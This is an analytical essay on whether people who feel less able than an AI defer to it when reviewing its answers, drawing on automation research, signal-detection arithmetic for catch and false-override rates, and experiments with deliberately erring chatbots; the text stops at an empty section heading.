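# How feeling less intelligent than an AI affects people's willingness to overrule it

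## What overruling an AI means and what it is to feel outmatched

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a person check its work. A radiologist reads a scan after a program has marked it, a teacher looks over machine-assigned grades, and a programmer approves code that a language model wrote. These checks only protect people if the reviewer is willing to reject the machine's answer when it is wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied that willingness for decades, mostly in factories and cockpits. Reviewers now often believe that the system is cleverer than they are, and that belief may change how they check its work.

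In autumn 2025, teams of software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada had one semester to design and build a web application, many of them with tools they had never used. An AI assistant could supply code immediately, so students asked it which files the system needed and what to put in them. Some got back code they could not follow, and some suspected mistakes but carried on anyway. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) draw on surveys and focus groups with 43 of these students, and argue that the students came to feel less competent because the AI seemed to know more than they did. This section is about the moment when a person doubts an answer, thinks "it knows more than I do", and accepts it. The students were also short of time and expected to use AI, however, so their case alone cannot show which of these pressures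 led them to accept answers they doubted.

### The terms

A reviewer is a person who sees an AI's output and can accept, change or reject it. They overrule the AI when they reject or replace its answer. Felt inferiority is the reviewer's belief, true or not, that the AI is better than they are at the task. This belief is specific to the task, so a doctor may feel outmatched at spotting small nodules but not at deciding what to do about them.

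Deference means accepting the AI's answer because it is the AI's, without weighing one's own evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar idea from the philosophy of expertise. On one strict view in that field, an authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A reviewer who reads the AI's argument, finds it better than their own and changes their mind has not deferred in this sense. Deference and persuasion look identical in a log of decisions, which is one reason the subject is hard to study.

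Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that reviewers overrule, and the false override rate is the share of its right answers that they overrule. Suppose an AI gives 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer overrules 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 180 right ones. The catch rate is 40% and the false override rate is 5%. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, since a reviewer who overrules every answer has a perfect catch rate.

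When the answer is a number, such as a forecast, researchers often use a measure called the weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40%, hears 80% from the AI and settles on 70% has a weight of advice of 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

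A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation puts among an AI's outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a reviewer, called the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

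### What felt inferiority is not

Trust in the AI is the concept closest to feeling outmatched by it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust concerns the machine, whereas feeling outmatched is a comparison between oneself and the machine, and either can occur without the other. An engineer can trust a spell-checker without feeling outmatched by it. One of the Victoria students saw the AI as capable but untrustworthy, likening it to a friend who seems really smart and has been manipulating you.

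Trust is also a poor predictor of how much people depend on automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations between trust and dependence reported in earlier studies. The average was about 0.15, which means that trust explained roughly 2% of the variance in dependence. The individual correlations varied widely, from −0.23 to 0.71, and some were based on as few as six people.

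Low effort differs from feeling outmatched, because a reviewer who finds checking tedious never forms a view, while an outmatched reviewer forms one and discounts it. A bonus for accuracy should help to tell them apart, since it gives a lazy reviewer a reason to check but gives someone who thinks the AI is cleverer no new reason to trust their own judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes close to this test, using advice that was usually wrong. People with access to the AI replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often incorrect, and felt more confident about them. Rewarding accuracy led them to rely on the AI less and override it more often, so low effort was part of the explanation. But the advice still suppressed "I don't know". That remaining effect need not come from feeling inferior either, since the paper suggests that a fluent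 answer may lower the point at which people decide they know enough to respond.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect evidence against it. The term describes a pattern of behaviour, which can have quite ordinary causes. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had other tasks to do missed failures in a highly reliable automatic system, while people who only had to watch the system caught almost all of them. Highly experienced pilots with other tasks also missed failures, and it seems unlikely that this was because they thought themselves incompetent. Some writers include a belief about relative ability in the concept. Patton, for example, describes automation bias as a state in which people think the automation is good enough or better than they are. It seems wiser to leave that belief out of the definition, so that researchers can ask whether it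 causes the behaviour.

Fear of blame can also keep people from overruling an AI, even when they are fairly sure it is wrong. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a randomised online experiment, participants penalised radiologists who recommended less testing than the AI did, but on average not those who recommended more. A radiologist who expects that reaction has a motive to go along with the AI when it recommends more testing than they would, even if they trust their own judgement. Blame of this kind discourages overruling in one direction only, whereas feeling outmatched should discourage it in both, which helps to tell the two apart. In practice, people often report them together. One doctor in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, worried both about misreading the image and about the medicolegal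 consequences of acting on the mistake.

### The confidence gap

The idea that people hand over control when their trust in a machine exceeds their confidence in themselves comes from research on machine operators. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, parts of which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. As faults came and went, the operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Those with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controllers.

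The confidence gap is a person's confidence in the AI minus their confidence in themselves on the same task. Someone who rates the AI at 8 out of 10 and themselves at 5 has a gap of +3. Felt inferiority is a gap above zero. Lee and Moray measured trust, which is broader than belief in the machine's ability, so the modern version is slightly narrower than theirs.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, fitted a model of trust and self-confidence over time that accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit, but the model also included each operator's standing bias for or against automation, so the fit is not due to the gap between trust and self-confidence alone.

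Patton ran a larger and simpler test with about 150 undergraduates. They managed a simulated warehouse and twice chose whether to switch on an alert, correct 86% of the time, that told them when to dispatch a truck. The more often students used the alert, the less their self-confidence exceeded their trust in it. Trust alone distinguished only the students who never used it from the rest. However, Patton collected the ratings after the choices, so the choices may have influenced them. Self-confidence was also only loosely related to skill. In the harder condition, the students dispatched fewer trucks on time (57% against 63%) but felt about as capable as before.

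The same pattern appears with generative AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with the option of asking for an AI's plan. People were more likely to ask if they had more confidence in the AI, and less likely if they had more confidence in themselves. The two effects were nearly equal in size (coefficients of 1.64 and −1.68 on standardised scales), as one would expect if people acted on the difference between the two kinds of confidence. The relative strength of the two effects may vary with the task, since *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that beliefs about the AI influenced delegation more strongly than self-confidence did.

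These findings don't carry over directly to review, because the plant operators, warehouse students and event planners were deciding whether to use a machine, while a reviewer already has the machine's answer and must decide whether to let it stand. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is closer to review because participants answered a problem, saw the AI's answer and could then switch. Participants who were more confident in their first answer had lower odds of adopting the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), after adjusting for whether each answer was correct. The analysis was exploratory and covers only the self-confidence half of the gap.

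### Two rival predictions

If the confidence gap carries over to review, feeling outmatched makes people defer. As the gap widens, they overrule the AI less often, and both the catch rate and the false override rate fall. The rival prediction is that feeling outmatched makes people defensive, because an AI that does their job better than they do threatens their standing. They dismiss the AI and overrule it more often, so the false override rate rises.

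Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI daily. One said some doctors are "afraid to argue with it" and accept its answer even when it is wrong. Another described clinicians with an "ego mindset" who believe AI can never be better than them and ignore its output.

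These are impressions of other people, and the second supports the defensive prediction less than it seems to. A doctor who sincerely thinks that the AI is worse has a negative confidence gap, so the operator research would also predict that they ignore it. The cardiac clinicians in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* seem to be of this kind. They doubted the AI when it disagreed with them, and they had found coronary disease on scans that it had reported as normal or low risk. Clinicians also disagree about whether AI is more or less expert than they are. Those in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* variously likened a second opinion from AI to one from a more expert colleague, a peer or a less expert one. A defensive person, by contrast, suspects that the AI is better and resists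 it for that reason. Interviews will rarely reveal this motive, but experiments can, by changing how able the AI appears while keeping its answers the same.

Both predictions matter more because people who feel less intelligent than an AI are now often right. Victoria students who had never started a JavaScript project were surely right that the AI knew more about it than they did. In the event-planning experiment, plans from people who took the AI's advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, against 27% for people who declined it. Lack and colleagues object that in medicine very few of the studies claiming that AI beats clinicians had a design that could show it. They are mainly criticizing studies of diagnostic programs that researchers scored on held-back test data, and their objection is a good reason to establish superiority task by task. But advising reviewers in general to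 think better of themselves would still often mean asking them to believe something false. The practical question is what happens to checking when the AI is better on average. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed one key step from each of the AI's event plans before anyone saw it. The missing step appeared in 30% of the plans from people who declined the advice and 15% of the plans from people who took it. Neither confidence in the AI nor confidence in oneself predicted who would include the step, though so few people did that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

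## When a reviewer should overrule an AI that is usually right

A reviewer who is worse than an AI at a task can still improve the AI's work if they object mainly when it is wrong. The more often the AI is right, the better the reviewer must be at telling its mistakes from its correct answers.

### The bar that the AI's accuracy sets

Take questions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Overruling a wrong answer then always gives the right one, and overruling a right answer always gives the wrong one. Let a be the share of questions that the AI gets right, h the reviewer's catch rate and f their false override rate. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens on a(1 − f) of the questions. It is also right if the AI was wrong and the reviewer overruled it, which happens on (1 − a)h of them. So

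final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

With no reviewer, accuracy is simply a. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, meaning that (1 − a)h is larger than af. Rearranging gives

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If it is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the figure is 9, and at 99% it is 99.

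This standard is hard to meet. The reviewer in the earlier example, who overruled 40% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, falls just short of it. Their ratio is 8 and the AI was right 90% of the time, so 179 of the 200 answers are correct after their review, compared with 180 from the AI alone. The standard is even higher when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can spot a mistake and replace it with another wrong answer.

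When judging a single answer, a reviewer should weigh the evidence of an error against how often the AI is right. Suppose the reviewer notices something that is 20 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, there is now a 69% chance that this answer is wrong, and the reviewer should overrule it. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the chance is only 17%, and the reviewer should look further but not yet overrule it.

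### Ability and readiness

Reviewers differ in how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and in how much doubt they need before they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating the two with signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise.

In this model, every answer arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, and the two curves overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the curves' averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the reviewer finds right and wrong answers equally suspicious. The reviewer overrules the AI whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, the reviewer overrules more wrong answers but also more right ones,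 so the catch rate and the false override rate rise together.

Suppose two reviewers with d′ = 1 check an AI that is right 90% of the time. One objects readily, whenever suspicion is more than one standard deviation above its average for right answers, which gives f = 0.16 and h = 0.50. The other is more deferential and sets the threshold at two standard deviations, which gives f = 0.023 and h = 0.16. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers. Its last row uses the threshold that maximizes accuracy, about 2.7 standard deviations.

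| Reviewer | Right answers overruled (of 900) | Wrong answers overruled (of 100) | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Readier to object | 144 | 50 | 806 |
| More deferential | 21 | 16 | 895 |
| Most accurate threshold | 3 | 4 | 901 |

The reviewer who overrules more readily lowers accuracy to about 81%. The deferential one keeps it at about 90%, slightly below the AI's own score, and misses 84% of the errors. Even with the best possible threshold, either reviewer would add only about one correct answer in a thousand. A reviewer with d′ = 2 who uses the best threshold catches 46% of the errors and raises accuracy to 93%. When the AI is this good, how much a reviewer can improve accuracy depends almost entirely on their ability to recognise its mistakes.

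People manage a d′ of roughly 1. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it was right and a person's first judgement differed, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong and the person's first judgement differed, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. If people who already agreed with the AI left its answer alone, these averages imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false override rate of about 18%. The ratio is then 2.5, below the 3.3 required for an AI of this accuracy, and d′ is about 0.8. Pooled averages allow only a rough estimate, and the datasets differed a good deal, but overall these people were too stubborn rather than too deferential.

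Telling reviewers to trust the AI more or less only moves their threshold for overruling it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measured how much that could achieve. They compared real participants with an ideal participant who accepts the AI's answers just as often, but on the best-chosen questions. The gap between the two measures the loss from poor discrimination, and the rest of the loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little. They applied the method to an earlier experiment with law school admission test questions, whose researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did accept the AI's answers too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

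Taking more time doesn't obviously help people tell when the AI is wrong, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to stick to their own answer, whether the AI was wrong or right. A lower threshold for overruling the AI would produce this pattern, but people chose their own pace, so harder questions may explain some of it. Higher stakes made no significant difference, and if anything people with more at stake tended to defer more to a wrong AI.

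A more promising approach is to send reviewers only the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI answers 600 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 60% accuracy, so that it is right 90% of the time overall. On the hard questions the bar is only 1.5, well below the readier reviewer's ratio of about 3. If that reviewer checks only the hard questions, the number of correct hard answers rises from 60 to 70. This assumes that someone can tell in advance which questions are hard and, optimistically, that the reviewer spots errors as well on hard questions as on easy ones. The AI's own confidence may help identify the hard questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

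### What accuracy leaves out

Judged on accuracy alone, the deferential reviewer scores far better than the one readier to overrule the AI, and a reviewer who approves everything unread scores better than both. This is because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a small rise in the rate of false overrides outweighs a large rise in the rate of errors caught. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that people who follow an accurate AI on everything can score well while merely complying with it. An organisation that rewards reviewers for accuracy may therefore be training them to approve answers without checking them, and it may never notice unless it measures the catch rate, for example by planting errors.

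The override rate is no better as a measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They are always right if they reject only its wrong answers, but right only a third of the time if they reject only its right ones.

Some researchers instead record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, and look only at cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two such measures. Relative AI-reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures capture how people respond to disagreement, but they leave out the AI's errors that people would have made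 anyway. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people had independently made the same mistake in over 40% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so they let more than half of all wrong answers through even though they rejected 80% of the ones they disagreed with.

Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs k times as much as overruling a right one, as when a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan. Review then pays for itself if

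h/f > a/((1 − a)k)

With a = 0.90 and k = 10, the bar for overruling the AI drops from 9 to 0.9. If each false override counts as one unit of harm, the total harm per 1,000 answers is 1,000 units for the AI alone, 861 with the deferential reviewer and 644 with the readier one. The readier reviewer is better than the deferential one whenever k is above about 3.6. If false overrides are the worse mistake, the bar rises.

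Whether a review process works therefore depends on which outcomes an organisation counts. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The deferential reviewer fails that test on accuracy but passes it if a missed error counts ten times as much, because the review then cuts the weighted total of errors by 14%. It seems sensible for an organisation to set k before review starts, since otherwise each reviewer will set it privately through their choice of threshold.

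### Replacing one's own view or adding to it

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Linda Zagzebski argues that once people know what an expert thinks, the expert's belief should replace their own reasons. She sees this as part of treating someone as an authority, and as justified when a person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who developed it for practical authorities, which tell people what to do.

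The main argument for replacing one's own judgment with an authority's is based on track records, and Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces it to Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do and I always follow it, my error rate falls to match the authority's. If I sometimes follow my own opinion instead, I bring back some of my extra mistakes.

On the rival total-evidence view, an authority's opinion is a weighty piece of evidence that people should combine with their own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this view to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. Lange would have users defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference in any of four circumstances:

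- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The worked case gives the track-record argument some support. Both the readier and the deferential reviewer mixed their own judgement with the AI's, and both scored below the 90% they would have got by always following it. But this only shows that weighing the evidence badly is worse than deferring. The reviewer with the most accurate threshold also used their own evidence and beat the AI, though only by about one answer in a thousand. A reviewer who weighs everything correctly can't do worse on average under the total-evidence view than under replacement.

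Weighing correctly also requires knowing how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. If a reviewer with d′ = 1 believes the figure is 75% and sets their threshold to match, accuracy falls to 88%. If they believe it is 99%, they will almost never object, and accuracy stays at 90%. Overrating the AI is therefore nearly harmless to accuracy, unlike underrating it, but the reviewer then catches almost none of the AI's errors.

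That loss becomes serious when errors do a lot of harm. With k = 10, a reviewer who has set aside all their own reasons can't tell one answer from another, so they can only accept everything, for a total loss of 1,000, or reject everything, for a loss of 900. A reviewer who keeps their own evidence and chooses the best threshold for overruling reduces the total to about 584, but overrules roughly a third of the right answers. That is tolerable if overruling means ordering another test, and much less so if it means cancelling an operation. So the total-evidence view seems the better guide for reviewers, at least when errors do a lot of harm and reviewers have evidence of their own worth weighing.

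Jäger objects to replacement because authorities are not omniscient. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, though he could not know whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Defenders of replacement answer that an expert usually has considered such reasons, so weighing them again would count them twice. Jäger doubts this. If I learn that an expert shares my belief partly for the same reason I hold it, I learn something new about how good that reason is.

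The double-counting worry is stronger the more the reviewer's evidence overlaps with the AI's. If a mistake in a patient's record leads the AI to a wrong answer, the answer will also look fine to a reviewer who relies on the same record. If all their evidence is like this, they will be no more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones, so d′ falls to 0. A reviewer who still overrules 16% of answers then reduces accuracy to 77%, and one who overrules 2.3% reduces it to 88%. On the total-evidence view, this reviewer should also give their own judgement no weight, so in practice the view is equivalent to replacement here. But a reviewer who has just spoken to the patient and knows that the record is wrong has the kind of reason that Lange's fourth condition describes, and under replacement they would have to ignore it.

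People's errors do overlap with those of AI. Berger and colleagues also tested a method in which one person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 47% of the time, even though the first person had got the question right. The cases that fooled the AI were evidently hard for people too. (The method still beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because people sided with the AI more often when it was right.)

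### How far to move towards a number

When the answer is a number, replacement amounts to a weight of advice of 1 every time. Whether that is too much depends on how large the errors are on each side and on whether they coincide. Suppose neither the person nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low. Let σ_H and σ_A be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's errors and the AI's, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The weight of advice that minimises the average squared error is

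(σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's and unrelated to them, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.8, and the average squared error is 20% lower than the AI's alone. So even a much less accurate person can improve the estimate. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 1, and the person's estimate adds nothing.

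Byun and Wilder measured such correlations between people's predictions and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026). The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. They then combined the human and AI predictions using a cautious rule, designed to help even if nobody knows exactly how good the AI is. Adding the AI's predictions did not measurably improve the forecasts on ForecastBench and slightly improved those about the experiments. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the ForecastBench correlation to about 0.5, so prompting can reduce the overlap, though most of the other prompts they tried changed it little.

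An observed weight of advice of 0.7 therefore doesn't show by itself whether someone relies on the AI too much or too little. An average weight also has the same weakness as an override rate. Someone who moves 70% of the way towards each of ten forecasts gets the same score as someone who adopts the seven good ones and ignores the three bad ones. The measure is also undefined when the person's first estimate matches the advice, because there is no distance to move.

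### How human-AI pairs have performed

The formula does not establish whether real reviewers meet its threshold. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly reflect how people handle AI advice. On average, human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

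When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In one experiment in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, so the bar was about 2.7 for both. On bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair reached 69%, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In the terms used here, those people probably had a higher d′.

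Most of those experiments used older AI systems that did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments had also tested the AI by itself. Overseers of AI systems stronger than themselves have also failed to do better than they would have by always deferring to the AI.

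In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the work between the person and the AI made a significant difference to how well pairs did. In the 2026 update, pairs had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI explained itself, and they did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Both analyses pool overall performance, not catch rates, so they can't show whether pairs fell short of the AI because people overruled too many of its right answers or accepted too many of its wrong ones.

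## Whether feeling less able than the AI makes people defer

Researchers can measure how people respond to an AI's mistakes by deciding in advance when it will be wrong. Two groups did this on a large scale in 2026, and both found that people whose AI was wrong did much worse than people with no AI. Neither group measured whether people felt less able than the AI, so it is harder to establish that this feeling made them defer.

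### Puzzles and a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each participant answered seven short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants were free to ask a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Its answers always sounded confident and included a short explanation.

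The table shows the share of puzzles people got right in the first experiment and in the third, which also tested payment and feedback.

| Participants | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This gives a catch rate (wrong answers overruled) of about 20% and a false override rate (right answers overruled) of about 7%.

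The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If all of that fall came from the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, then on balance it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of them, which is still a lot given that people were free to ignore it.

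Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. The 73.2% figure is lower than the one from Study 1 partly because it includes people who received payment and feedback.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, they inferred the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, so they also count anyone persuaded by the chatbot's explanation as having surrendered.

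Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed the wrong answers. In Study 1, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following them, while people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, had about a quarter of the odds. In Study 2, trust again predicted following the wrong answers but fluid intelligence did not, although both did in the pooled data. Trust and fluid intelligence were only weakly related, so the trusting participants weren't simply the less able ones.

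These results fit the idea that people defer to an AI they think is cleverer, but they don't test it. Shaw and Nave list people's beliefs about their own reasoning ability as a likely influence and leave it for others to examine. They instead measured people's confidence in answers they had already given. In Study 1 it was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence in an answer is a poor measure of confidence in one's own ability, because a person can feel outmatched by an AI and also feel surer of an answer because the AI supplied it.

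### What time, money and feedback changed

Time pressure does not seem to explain much of the deference. In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit cut accuracy when people worked without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people followed about the same share of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

Effort explains more than feeling less able does. In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They caught 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others caught 20%. They also overrode fewer of its right answers, about 8% compared with 12%.

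People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 0.3 to 1.2. If they had only become more suspicious, both rates would have risen. Much of the improvement probably came from better puzzle-solving in general, since accuracy without the chatbot also rose, from 42% to 64%. The people who received neither payment nor feedback evidently could have tried harder, with or without an AI.

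Even with payment and feedback, however, people did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it. Paid participants got 45.5% of the puzzles right when it was wrong, a drop of 19 percentage points. Among unpaid participants, the drop was 12 points. Shaw and Nave always gave the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The feedback is especially relevant to felt inferiority, because it showed people who had followed the chatbot to a wrong answer that it makes mistakes.

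### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro used an AI that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to invent an answer.

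The first two experiments tested only whether access to the AI changed how often people declined to answer. The other three also varied payment. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table gives the results without and with the AI.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
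|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | |
| 2, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

"I don't know" answers fell most in Experiment 1b, from 44% to 3%. In that experiment, people who asked for help saw one of three wrong answers that the AI had produced earlier. Accuracy across the unpaid groups fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Many people would therefore have answered correctly without the AI, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. In Experiment 4, people saw the AI's answer whether or not they asked for it, as most reviewers would, and the results were much the same.

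Payment made people more careful. In Experiment 3, where a reminder of the stakes came with every question, paid people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Among people with the AI, those who were paid also gave more correct answers in all three experiments. Among people without it, payment made little difference to accuracy except in Experiment 2. But even paid people with the AI rarely declined to answer, and they did much worse than people without it.

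Their confidence helps to explain why. Only Experiment 2 measured it. Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it in the unpaid groups, and 37.7 and 73.5 in the paid groups. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 50% chance of being right. If people meant their ratings as probabilities, it made sense for those with the AI to answer, given how confident they were, but they were badly overconfident. They lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without the AI, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

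Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible delegation. The participants had no way of knowing how bad this AI was at these questions. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone who assumed that an AI would know more about film details than they did was making a reasonable guess about AI in general. The experiments show that this assumption can do harm, but not that it was unreasonable.

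They also do not show that the assumption influenced people. Marcoccia and colleagues offer three possible explanations: people trust the AI, having an answer available makes people see less downside in committing to one, or a fluent answer suppresses the doubt that would normally make someone pause. Only the first has much to do with how able the AI seems.

### Studies that measured self-confidence

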